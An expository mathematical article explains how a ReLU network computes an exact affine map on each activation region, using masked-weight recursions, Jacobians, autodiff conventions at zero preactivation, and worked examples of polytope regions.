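# Activation patterns and linear regions: how a ReLU network becomes an exact affine map on each piece of its input space

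## What is a ReLU network, and why is it piecewise linear?

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine maps, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix and add a fixed offset, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The ReLU is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Alston Householder used this function in 1941 in a mathematical abstraction of nerve networks, and since about 2010 it has been one of the most popular nonlinearities in practice. The ReLU's graph is made of two straight pieces, and a network with no other nonlinearity has no curved parts either. Its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the whole network, however deep, computes a single affine map. Because this equality is exact, it can be used to prove statements about the network's behaviour that no amount of testing could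 establish.

### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each number in its input x = (x₁, …, x_d) by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result, w·x + b, is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies an activation function, here the ReLU, to the preactivation to produce its output. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) credits the model to McCulloch and Pitts and describes the version with a step function, in which the neuron "fires" once the weighted sum passes the threshold −b. A ReLU neuron has the same threshold, but above it the output grows in proportion to the excess. The neuron is *on* when its preactivation is positive and *off* otherwise.

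A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. Write their weights as the rows of a matrix W and their biases as a vector b, and the layer's preactivations are Wx + b. This is an affine map: the linear map x ↦ Wx, plus an offset. The layer then applies the ReLU to each coordinate separately. In a feedforward network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer normally has no ReLU. The layers before it are the hidden layers. A network with two of them computes

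W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training is over they are just numbers, and the analysis below treats them that way.

Without the ReLUs, two consecutive layers would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one matrix and one offset. The same reduction works for any number of layers, so a deep network can compute more than a single affine map only because of its activation function.

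### Two neurons on one input

Petersen and Zech give a small case with a single input x and two neurons:

h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

Below x = 0, both neurons are off and h(x) = 0. Between 0 and ½, only the neuron with preactivation 2x is on, so h(x) = 2x. Beyond ½, both are on, so h(x) = 2x − (4x − 2) = 2 − 2x. The graph is flat until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = ½, and then keeps falling. It has two kinks, one per neuron, each where that neuron's preactivation crosses zero.

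Any connected line made of finitely many straight segments has a formula of this sort. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) constructs it by starting with the straight line that fits the leftmost segment and adding c · ReLU(x − k) for each kink at a point k, where c is the change of slope there. Each new term is zero to the left of k and adds c to the slope to the right. The function h has slopes 0, 2 and −2, so its slope changes by +2 at 0 and by −4 at ½. These changes are the coefficients in h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

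Stacking layers composes their functions, so consider h(h(x)) for x between 0 and 1. The inner h is straight on each side of ½. The outer h has a kink where its input is ½, and the inner h takes that value at x = ¼ and x = ¾. The composite therefore has kinks at ¼ and ¾ as well as the one it inherits at ½, and its slopes are 4, −4, 4 and −4. Between neighbouring kinks it is an affine function of an affine function, and so is affine. Composition can also remove kinks. Since h never exceeds 1, ReLU(h(x) − 2) is zero everywhere and has neither of h's kinks. Repeated composition can multiply the number of pieces very quickly, but this doesn't establish how many a realistic network has.

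Adding two such functions also preserves piecewise linearity, because the sum can have a kink only where one of the summands has one. A ReLU network uses only sums, scalings, offsets and compositions of this kind, so it computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Petersen and Zech point out that "linear" is a loose convention here, since the pieces are affine.

Conversely, every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, is exactly the function of some ReLU network. This result appears in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016). Petersen and Zech prove it by writing the function as a maximum of minimums of its affine pieces, then building the maximum out of neurons with the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Their bound on the network's width grows like d·n·2ⁿ for n affine functions of d inputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee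 a small network. Researchers are still studying how few hidden layers suffice, for instance in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026).

### From kinks to polytopes

If a neuron's weights are not all zero, its preactivation w·x + b is zero at a point when there is one input, on a line when there are two, and on a plane when there are three. In general, it is zero on a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension less than the space around it. A hyperplane cuts the space into two *half-spaces*. A neuron in the first layer is on for inputs in one half-space and off for inputs in the other.

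The points that satisfy several such conditions form an intersection of half-spaces. A set like this, defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, is called a *polytope*. Many authors reserve the word for bounded sets, but here it also covers unbounded ones, such as infinite bands and wedges. A polytope is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2023), in *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks*, work through a two-neuron network that shows all this on a page. Its task is a version of exclusive-or: with inputs of +1 or −1, the output should be positive when the two inputs differ and negative when they agree. The network is

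f(x, y) = 2 ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4 ReLU(x + y) − 1.

This is a stretched and shifted copy of the function h from above, with x + y as its input. The kinks are now the parallel lines x + y = −1 and x + y = 0, which divide the plane into three bands. The output is −1 in the band where both neurons are off, 2x + 2y + 1 in the middle band, and −2x − 2y + 1 where both are on. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both lie on the line x + y = 0 and give 1, while (1, 1) gives −3 and (−1, −1) gives −1, so the classifier is right on all four.

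Two neurons have four possible on/off combinations, but there are only three bands. The fourth combination would require both x + y > 0 and x + y ≤ −1, which no input satisfies.

Questions about polytopes often reduce to a *linear program*, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Efficient algorithms can solve these even with very many variables. For example, to find the lowest output of the exclusive-or network on its middle band, we minimise 2x + 2y + 1 subject to −1 ≤ x + y ≤ 0. The answer is −1, reached everywhere on the edge x + y = −1. A solver can also detect that a list of inequalities has no solution, so we can use it to check whether a combination of switches ever occurs. The network is not affine over the whole plane, so minimising its output there is not a linear program, which is one reason to identify the pieces.

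The *Jacobian* of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The Jacobian of an affine map Ax + c is A at every point. In the middle band of the exclusive-or network, the Jacobian is the single row (2, 2), and on the two kink lines it does not exist. Sattelberg and colleagues note that the Jacobian at a point inside a piece, together with the network's output at that point, determines the affine map for the whole piece. Deep-learning software already computes derivatives, so the local matrix is easy to get.

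### Adversarial perturbations and verification

Two measures of how far an input has moved come up often in this subject. The *l2 norm* is the straight-line length of the move, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *l-infinity norm* is the largest change in any one coordinate. A move of (0.3, −0.4) has l2 norm 0.5 and l-infinity norm 0.4. For an image, an l-infinity bound of δ means that no pixel value changes by more than δ. The inputs within l-infinity distance δ of a given point form a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional counterpart. This is a polytope with two inequalities per coordinate, which can be used directly as constraints in a linear program, whereas the corresponding l2 ball is round and can't be described exactly by finitely many linear inequalities.

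An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. Petersen and Zech's definition requires that the classifier be right about the original input and wrong about the altered one, that the two inputs be at most δ apart, and that both have the same true class. The last condition excludes changes that actually turn a panda into a wombat, because the classifier should then change its label. In their example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes the network label it "wombat", although a person still sees a panda.

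One reason a classifier can be sensitive to small input changes is that their effects add up. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of a single affine score with 1,000 inputs, and every weight is +1 or −1. Shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 10, even though no single input changes noticeably. Petersen and Zech apply this reasoning to ReLU networks, provided the altered input stays in the same affine piece as the original. The size of the pieces is therefore directly relevant to robustness.

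*Verifying* a network means proving a statement about its output for every input in some set. A typical statement is that all inputs within distance δ of a given image receive the same label. Testing can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, because the set contains infinitely many inputs. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its output, the label is the same across the set whenever the lowest and highest outputs have the same sign. Computing those two numbers exactly is hard. Petersen and Zech describe an alternative that takes less computation, which passes an interval through the network layer by layer to get outer bounds on the output. If these bounds have the same sign, the label never changes, but opposite signs are inconclusive because the true range may be narrower. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*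 (2026), formal verification is one reason for interest in the geometry of these networks, and in particular in listing their regions.

### An example network

A ReLU network with two hidden layers of two neurons each is small enough to work out by hand and still shows the effects of a second layer. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both feed each neuron in the first hidden layer. The outputs of that layer, h₁ and h₂, both feed each neuron in the second, whose outputs are g₁ and g₂. These feed a single output y, which has no ReLU. The sign of y is the predicted class.

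In matrix form, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with b₁ = (−1, 0). W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 2), with b₂ = (2, −8). W₃ is the single row (1, −1), with b₃ = −4. The table shows the values at each step as the network processes the input (3, 2).

| Quantity | Preactivation | Value at (3, 2) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 4 | 4 |
| h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| g₁ | h₁ − h₂ + 2 | 5 | 5 |
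| g₂ | h₁ + 2h₂ − 8 | −2 | 0 |
| y | g₁ − g₂ − 4 | 1 | no ReLU |

The output is 1, so (3, 2) belongs to the positive class. Three of the hidden neurons are on and one, g₂, is off.

With those four switches fixed, the network computes an affine map. A neuron that is on passes its preactivation along unchanged, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, as it would if its weights and bias were zero. Every step of the calculation is therefore affine, and the steps combine into a single matrix and a single offset, just as they did without the ReLUs. The same argument works for a ReLU network of any size and for any input, not just (3, 2). *Navigating the Deep* (2025), a paper on extracting the weights of neural networks, states the general result that if two inputs switch on the same neurons in every layer, the network applies the same affine map to both.

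## How do masked weights turn the network into one affine map?

A hidden neuron that is on multiplies its preactivation by 1, and one that is off multiplies it by 0. Multiplying by a constant is linear. So if we know an input's *activation pattern*, the list of zeros and ones recording which hidden neurons are off and on, we can replace every ReLU with a constant matrix and multiply the layers together.

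### Replacing the ReLU with a mask

Let z be the vector of preactivations in one layer. The layer's *mask* D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 in position i if zᵢ is positive and a 0 otherwise. Then

ReLU(z) = Dz.

For z = (5, −2), the mask D is diag(1, 0), and Dz = (5, 0). The equation ReLU(z) = Dz holds for every z, but D depends on z, so the ReLU is not linear overall. It is linear on any set of vectors with the same signs, because they share a mask. For example, (5, −2) and (0.1, −300) both have the mask diag(1, 0).

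The ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, so a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ combinations of masks. For each combination, every layer is a fixed affine map. Other activation functions can also be written as multiplication by a factor, but the factor may not stay fixed. The smooth function tanh, for example, multiplies a nonzero z by tanh(z)/z, which changes whenever the size of z changes.

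The mask can act on the parameters instead of the preactivations. If a layer has weights W, biases b and mask D, its output is D(Wx + b) = (DW)x + Db. The layer's *masked weights* are DW, which is W with zeros in the rows of the inactive neurons, and Db, which is b with zeros in the same positions.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) starts with a single hidden layer, where the output is W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Multiplying this out gives the matrix W₂DW₁ and the offset W₂Db₁ + b₂.

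### The recursion

In a deeper network, we apply this step once per layer. Suppose that, for inputs with a given activation pattern, the preactivations in layer k are Vₖx + aₖ. The ReLU multiplies them by Dₖ. The next layer then multiplies the result by Wₖ₊₁ and adds bₖ₊₁, so its preactivations are

Wₖ₊₁Dₖ(Vₖx + aₖ) + bₖ₊₁.

Collecting the terms that contain x and those that don't gives the recursion:

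- V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁
- Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖVₖ
- aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁

The last step gives the network's output, since the output layer has no ReLU. This final matrix and offset are the *local affine map*.

Each Vₖ has one row per neuron in layer k and one column per network input. Each row holds the weights that neuron would need if it read the input directly. We can find the masks one layer at a time. The signs of V₁x + a₁ give D₁, which gives V₂ and a₂, then the signs of V₂x + a₂ give D₂, and so on. An ordinary forward pass that records the signs of the preactivations finds the same masks.

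The recursion also gives an affine map for activation patterns that no input produces. In the exclusive-or network, no input turns the first neuron off and the second one on, but substituting those masks still gives the affine function −4x − 4y − 1. A local affine map describes the network only on inputs that have its pattern. A finite list of linear inequalities identifies those inputs.

### The closed form

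Substituting each step of the recursion into the next removes the intermediate matrices. For two hidden layers, the result is

V₃ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

a₃ = b₃ + W₃D₂b₂ + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁.

The affine map of a network with m hidden layers has the matrix Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ⋯D₁W₁, with a mask Dᵢ between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices. Its offset is a sum of m + 1 terms, one for each bias vector. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) write out this sum term by term in *AffineLens*, a method for listing a network's affine pieces.

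Each term in the offset is a bias vector passed through the rest of the network. b₃ is added at the output, with no ReLU after it, so it appears unchanged. b₂ passes through the second layer's mask and then the output weights, while b₁ passes through both masks and both later weight matrices. The mask zeroes an inactive neuron's output, which removes both the neuron's own bias and its input from earlier layers.

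The offset is the output the network would give at x = 0 if the masks stayed fixed. This can differ from the network's actual output at zero, because that input may have a different activation pattern.

The matrix entry for output i and input j is a sum over all paths from that input to that output that pass only through active neurons. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Turning off one neuron removes every path through it, which can change many entries at once.

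### Two inputs to the example network

The example network has three active hidden neurons at (3, 2), and at (1, 3) the neuron h₂ is off as well as g₂.

| Quantity | At (3, 2) | At (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Preactivations in layer 1 | (4, 1) | (3, −2) |
| D₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 0) |
| V₂ = W₂D₁W₁ | rows (0, 2) and (3, −1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| a₂ = W₂D₁b₁ + b₂ | (1, −9) | (1, −9) |
| Preactivations in layer 2 | (5, −2) | (5, −5) |
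| D₂ | diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) |
| V₃ = W₃D₂V₂ | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| a₃ = W₃D₂a₂ + b₃ | −3 | −3 |
| Local affine map | 2x₂ − 3 | x₁ + x₂ − 3 |

Both maps give the output 1 at their own input, which agrees with the ordinary forward pass. At (3, 2), the first input has no local effect on the output, although all its outgoing weights are nonzero, because the contributions of its paths cancel. Since g₂ is off, only paths through g₁ contribute. From x₁ to y, the path through h₁ contributes 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 and the path through h₂ contributes 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1. From x₂, the corresponding contributions are 1 and (−1) · (−1) · 1 = 1, which add up to 2.

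At (1, 3) the neuron h₂ is off, so each input reaches the output only through h₁ and g₁, and both coefficients are 1. The offset is still −3, the sum of −4 from b₃, 2 from b₂ and −1 from b₁. Turning h₂ off leaves the offset unchanged only because the bias of h₂ is zero.

The two maps are equal wherever x₁ = x₂, which is also where the preactivation of h₂ is zero. They must agree there because the network's function is continuous and h₂ is the only neuron that switches between these two patterns. Their offset, −3, differs from the network's output at zero. At (0, 0), both neurons in the first layer output zero, g₁ outputs 2, and the network returns −2.

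### The same map in other notations

Several fields use this construction, but their different notation can make it hard to recognize. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) write the masks as diagonal matrices Σ and give the product and the sum directly. Their V and a are the same quantities as here. They compute V and a for every hidden layer as well as the output, because the hidden layers' rows describe where the activation pattern changes.

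Work on control often uses sets to record which neurons are active. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) study neural barrier functions, which are networks whose sign marks out the states in which a controller should keep a system such as a robot. They collect the active neurons in a set S, and their recursion gives every neuron outside S zero weights and a zero bias. This is the masked-weights construction with the matrices transposed. The placement of the mask matters when we compare formulas. Zhang and colleagues introduce their vectors as a formula for each neuron's preactivation, but for an inactive neuron the formula gives zero, which is its output. The rows of Vₖ keep the negative preactivation, and we need that value to know how close the neuron is to switching on.

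*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls the local affine map the "collapsed network output". The paper defines it for any list of zeros and ones, whether or not an input produces that list, and tracks the functions before and after each mask separately. One example network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each, with all biases zero. For the pattern 110110, the first layer outputs (x, y, 0), the second outputs (−x + y, y, 0), and the output weights (1, −1, 1) then give −x.

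The formulas extend to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative preactivations by a small slope such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. Wei and colleagues replace each 0 on the diagonal with this slope, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. Pooling, normalisation and attention need separate treatment.

### Why the matrix is the Jacobian

Each preactivation varies continuously with the input. If none is zero at a given input, any small enough change to that input leaves their signs, and therefore the masks, unchanged. Near that input, the network equals Vx + a, and its Jacobian is V.

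The chain rule gives the same product. The ReLU's derivative is 1 for a positive preactivation and 0 for a negative one, so the Jacobian of a layer of ReLUs is D. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the steps gives W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. D is therefore both the matrix that replaces the layer's ReLUs and their Jacobian. This holds only for functions made of straight pieces through the origin. For tanh, the factor that would replace the function, tanh(z)/z, differs from the derivative, 1 − tanh²(z).

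Deep-learning libraries compute derivatives by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to the operations in a program. According to *Autograd mechanics*, a page in PyTorch's documentation, PyTorch records the operations during the forward pass and then traces them backwards from the outputs to the inputs. For one output of a ReLU network, the backward pass starts with that output's row of weights and multiplies it by the last mask, the last hidden layer's weights, the mask before that, and so on. The result is one row of V. A program can get the whole matrix by computing the gradient of each output in turn, without constructing any masks.

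The offset then follows from one subtraction:

a = f(x) − Vx.

At (3, 2), this gives 1 − (0 · 3 + 2 · 2) = −3. At (1, 3), it gives 1 − (1 + 3) = −3. Both values agree with the recursion. Each row of V is the gradient of one of the network's raw outputs. Many classifiers convert these outputs to probabilities with an exponential function, and the gradient of a probability is not a row of V.

### The map is exact throughout the region

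The local affine map is easy to mistake for a first-order Taylor approximation, because both can be built from a derivative. The Taylor formula at a point x₀ is f(x₀) + J(x − x₀), where J is the Jacobian at x₀. For a curved function, it is normally exact only at x₀ and gets worse with distance. For example, the tangent to x² at 1 is 2x − 1, and its error at x is (x − 1)².

If f is a ReLU network, then f(x₀) = Vx₀ + a and J = V, so the Taylor formula simplifies to Vx + a. This equals the network's output for every input with the same activation pattern as x₀, however far it is from x₀. In the example network, (2, 0) has the same pattern as (3, 2). The map 2x₂ − 3 and the forward pass both give −3 at (2, 0), even though the predicted class is different from the one at (3, 2).

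The map may be badly wrong outside its region. At (5, 2), the neuron g₂ is on and the network outputs −3, but 2x₂ − 3 still gives 1. The Jacobian at (3, 2) can't reveal this error because a derivative depends only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the point, so the region where the map applies has to be found separately.

Chaudhari and Moura use this exactness to calculate probabilities. They assume that the input follows a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For a fixed activation pattern, they stack the affine formulas for all the hidden preactivations into one vector. The probability that the network uses that pattern's affine map is the probability that this vector has the pattern's signs, which they can calculate because an affine function of a normal vector is also normal.

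The exclusive-or network is simple enough that we can find the probability of each pattern with a table of the normal distribution. If x and y are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, their sum has mean 0 and variance 2. Both neurons are then off with probability about 0.24, only the first is on with probability 0.26, and both are on with probability 0.5. A larger network has far too many patterns to go through, so Chaudhari and Moura also propose an algorithm that searches for the most probable ones.

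### What each route costs

The recursion and reverse-mode automatic differentiation compute the same product of matrices. The recursion starts at the input and keeps a matrix with one column per input, while reverse-mode differentiation starts at the output and keeps a matrix with one row per output. Most classifiers have many more inputs than outputs, so working backward usually takes less computation.

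Suppose a network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and 10 outputs. A forward pass takes about 1.9 million multiplications. With dense matrices, the recursion needs 1,024 × 1,024 × 784 multiplications, or about 822 million, to form V₂, and another 8 million for the output matrix. Ten backward passes need about 18.5 million in total. Skipping inactive neurons reduces these figures but doesn't remove the gap between them.

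A forward pass is enough to find the masks, with only a small overhead. Croce and colleagues say the same of computing the matrices for every layer. But forming those matrices explicitly in the network just described takes over 400 times as many multiplications as the forward pass, although modern hardware is very efficient at large matrix products.

The recursion's additional work produces a row for each of the 2,048 hidden neurons, and we need these rows to describe the region. Getting them by backward differentiation would take a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron. If we need only the output's local map, backward differentiation is the better choice.

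We can evaluate the local map at another point without computing the matrix by running that point through the network with the original masks. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary forward pass. Running the zero vector through the same way gives the offset a.

### When a preactivation is exactly zero

A neuron with a preactivation of zero outputs zero whether its mask entry is 0 or 1, so the choice doesn't change the value of Vx + a at that input, but it can change V.

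At the input (2, 2), the preactivation of h₂ is zero. Counting h₂ as off gives x₁ + x₂ − 3, and counting it as on gives 2x₂ − 3. Both expressions equal 1 at (2, 2), but their gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 2). The network has a kink at this point, so it has no Jacobian there.

Croce and colleagues, Chaudhari and Moura, Wei and colleagues, and Stargalla and colleagues give a neuron with a preactivation of zero the value used for negative preactivations. Croce and colleagues also assume that the input is not on a border between regions. Zhang and colleagues instead include neurons with a preactivation of zero in their active set. They can't ignore the borders, because a system may pass through a border state and their safety conditions have to hold there too. For each border state, they consider all the activation patterns whose regions meet there.

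The main software libraries take the derivative of the ReLU at zero to be 0. JAX, a numerical computing library, documents this as an explicit exception. PyTorch's general rule for convex functions is to choose the subgradient with the smallest norm. A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the graph at the point and never rises above it. For the ReLU at zero, the subgradients are the numbers from 0 to 1, so the rule gives 0. In the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a PyTorch developer confirms this value and explains that the developers write the derivative formulas by hand, so the software does not check for convexity and apply the rule itself.

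The result can therefore depend on how the ReLU is coded. According to the thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, PyTorch's `maximum` has a gradient of 0.5 at a tie, so a ReLU written as the maximum of z and 0 would have a mask entry of 0.5 at zero. In the example network at (2, 2), this gives the gradient (0.5, 1.5), which differs from the gradients in both neighbouring regions. For the Julia programming language, JuliaDiff's *What to return for non-differentiable points* permits the derivative from either side of such a kink, or any value in between.

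A ReLU has just one kink, but earlier layers may send a large set of inputs to exactly that point, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*. The rarity of kinks is therefore not enough reason to ignore them. In their counterexample, the first function returns ½ for every input and the second is ReLU(y − ½) + ½. The combined function is constant and has no kinks, yet every input lands on the kink of the second function. In the example from Stargalla and colleagues, a whole region also lands on a kink. The third neuron in the second layer has a preactivation of zero throughout the region with pattern 110110, because its only incoming signal is from a neuron that is off.

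For ReLU networks, we can use the recursion to show that the convention for the mask at zero preactivation matters only on a set of inputs with zero volume. If a neuron's preactivation is zero throughout a region with nonempty interior, its row of Vₖ and its entry of aₖ must both be zero, so the mask's value has no effect. Otherwise, the preactivation is zero within that region only on part of a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many neurons and patterns, so the union of these sets also has zero volume.

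Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a much broader class of functions, made of countably many pieces that are smooth in a strong sense and have similarly well-behaved borders. They show that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative at almost every input, meaning everywhere except on a set with no volume. Continuity and differentiability almost everywhere are not enough, because they construct two such functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose composition has no derivative on a set of total length ½. Within their class, the derivative assigned at an isolated kink hardly matters, and their theorem would allow even a value of 2 for the ReLU at zero.

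The theorem guarantees a correct derivative at almost every input, but at the remaining inputs software can return a wrong value even where the derivative exists. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. At x = 0, both neurons have a preactivation of zero, and a library that takes the ReLU's derivative there to be 0 returns a slope of 0. Rounding to limited precision makes exact zeros more common in practice than the theorem might suggest, so it's worth checking that no preactivation is zero before treating a computed gradient as the matrix for a region.

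## What shape is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern?

We call the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern an *activation region*. It is a polytope with at most one flat side per hidden neuron, however deep the network is. The coefficients of the inequalities that describe it are the rows of Vₖ and the entries of aₖ for the hidden layers, which the recursion for the local affine map already computes.

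### One inequality per hidden neuron

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. Fix a list of zeros and ones, and let Pₖ be the set of inputs whose switches match the list in the first k hidden layers. P₀ is the whole input space. Suppose that Pₖ is an intersection of half-spaces. All inputs in Pₖ have the same masks up to layer k, so the preactivations in the next layer are Vₖ₊₁x + aₖ₊₁ throughout Pₖ. Take one neuron in that layer, and let v be its row of Vₖ₊₁ and α its entry of aₖ₊₁. To match the list at this neuron, x must satisfy one linear inequality, which is v·x + α > 0 if the neuron should be on and v·x + α ≤ 0 if it should be off. (If v is zero, the inequality holds everywhere or nowhere.) Pₖ₊₁ is the part of Pₖ that satisfies these inequalities for every neuron in the layer, so it is also an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex.

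Singla and Feizi (2019) give the same description in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, first for one hidden layer and then for any depth by adding one layer at a time.

The formula for a second-layer neuron is correct only where the first layer has the chosen switches. The first layer's inequalities must also hold, and they exclude every input where the formula would be wrong, so the argument is not circular. Stargalla and colleagues use this to show that the inequalities describe the correct set of inputs for any list of zeros and ones. If no input produces the list, the inequalities have no common solution.

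We can also see the convexity by moving along a line segment between two inputs with the same pattern. Each first-layer preactivation changes at a constant rate between two values on the same side of the threshold, so no neuron in that layer switches. The second layer's preactivations therefore also change at a constant rate, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. In the example network, the midpoint between (3, 2) and (2, 0) is (2.5, 1). Its four preactivations are 2.5, 1.5, 3 and −2.5, which are the averages of the values at the two endpoints.

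For the pattern of (3, 2), the inequalities are as follows.

| Neuron | Preactivation in the region | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (on) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 |
| h₂ (on) | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ > x₂ |
| g₁ (on) | 2x₂ + 1 | x₂ > −½ |
| g₂ (off) | 3x₁ − x₂ − 9 | 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 9 |

The region is a quadrilateral with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5), (17/6, −0.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The input (5, 2), where the map 2x₂ − 3 gave the wrong output, violates the last condition because 3 · 5 − 2 = 13.

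This quadrilateral contains its side on 3x₁ − x₂ = 9 but not the other three, because we count a preactivation of zero as off. That choice doesn't affect any neuron's output, so the local affine map is correct on the whole boundary, as Hinz and van de Geer prove in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2021). We can therefore replace every strict inequality with a weak one to get the form linear programs require.

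But weak inequalities can have solutions even when the strict ones have none. For example, two neurons with preactivations x and −x are never both on, yet x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 both hold at x = 0. To check whether a region has an interior, we can use a linear program to find the largest margin by which all the nonconstant inequalities hold at once. The region has an interior if this margin is positive and the constant inequalities are true.

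### Redundant inequalities

The number of inequalities is an upper limit on the number of faces of the region, because some inequalities may follow from the others. Singla and Feizi treat the two numbers as equal for a one-hidden-layer network. In the example network, the closed region where h₁ and h₂ are on and g₁ and g₂ are off satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≤ −½ and 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 9. The first and third inequalities imply that x₁ is at least 1.5 and x₂ is negative, so x₁ ≥ x₂ follows from them. The four inequalities therefore define a triangle, with corners (1.5, −0.5), (17/6, −0.5) and (2.5, −1.5).

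A linear program can detect a redundant inequality in any dimension. To test v·x + α ≥ 0, it minimises v·x + α subject to the other inequalities. If the minimum is zero or more, the others guarantee the inequality, so it is redundant. In the triangle, the minimum of x₁ − x₂ under the other three conditions is 2, so x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 is redundant. For the quadrilateral around (3, 2), the minimum of 2x₂ + 1 without the condition x₂ ≥ −½ is −2, at (2.5, −1.5), so that condition is necessary. The same test shows that the other three are necessary.

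We have to delete redundant inequalities one at a time, because two identical neurons each make the other's inequality redundant, but deleting both could enlarge the region. Once none are left, each remaining inequality gives one *facet*, a flat side with one dimension less than the region. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU*, quote this correspondence as a standard fact about polytopes. Testing for redundancy takes one linear program per hidden neuron, so a single region of a network with 784 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons requires 2,048 programs with 784 variables each.

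### Bent hyperplanes

Crossing a facet normally switches one neuron on or off. A neuron's *bent hyperplane* is the set of inputs where its preactivation is zero. For a first-layer neuron, this is an ordinary hyperplane. A later neuron has a different affine formula for each activation pattern of the earlier layers, so its bent hyperplane is flat within each region of those layers and can bend where those regions meet.

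In the example network, the bent hyperplane of g₂ has three pieces:

- Where both h₁ and h₂ are on, it is the segment of 3x₁ − x₂ = 9 from (2.5, −1.5) to (4.5, 4.5).
- Where only h₁ is on, it follows x₁ + x₂ = 9 up and to the left from (4.5, 4.5).
- Where only h₂ is on, it follows x₁ − x₂ = 4 down and to the left from (2.5, −1.5).

Where h₁ and h₂ are both off, the preactivation of g₂ is −8, so there is no fourth piece. The three pieces join because the preactivation is continuous. One bend is on the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches, and the other on x₁ + x₂ = 1, where h₁ switches. Hinz and van de Geer analyze a smaller network with two neurons in its first layer and one in its second. It has seven regions, and the zero set of its last neuron is also a line with two kinks.

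Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a bent hyperplane can intersect itself or be disconnected, although the term suggests a sheet that runs across the space. For example, with a single input x, the preactivation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1. Gaines and Bi draw a network with three first-layer neurons, whose lines cut the plane into seven regions. The zero set of its only second-layer neuron is a ring of six segments around the central triangle. The ring splits each of the six outer regions in two, for a total of thirteen regions.

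### Sign sequences and the polyhedral complex

An activation pattern doesn't record whether an input is on a boundary, because it assigns 0 to both zero and negative preactivations. The example network has the pattern 1010 at (1, 3), (3, 3) and (4.5, 4.5), with the neurons in the order h₁, h₂, g₁, g₂. A *sign sequence* distinguishes the two cases by using 1 for a positive preactivation, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative preactivation. The sequence is (1, −1, 1, −1) at (1, 3), which is inside a region; (1, 0, 1, −1) at (3, 3), which is on a side; and (1, 0, 1, 0) at (4.5, 4.5), which is at a corner.

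The closed regions, their sides and their corners together form a *polyhedral complex*. This is a finite collection of polytopes that includes all the faces of its members, and in which any two members that meet do so in a common face. Grigsby and Lindsey construct it by pulling each layer's hyperplanes back to the input space and subdividing the pieces that the earlier layers made. The example network's complex has ten regions, fourteen sides and five corners.

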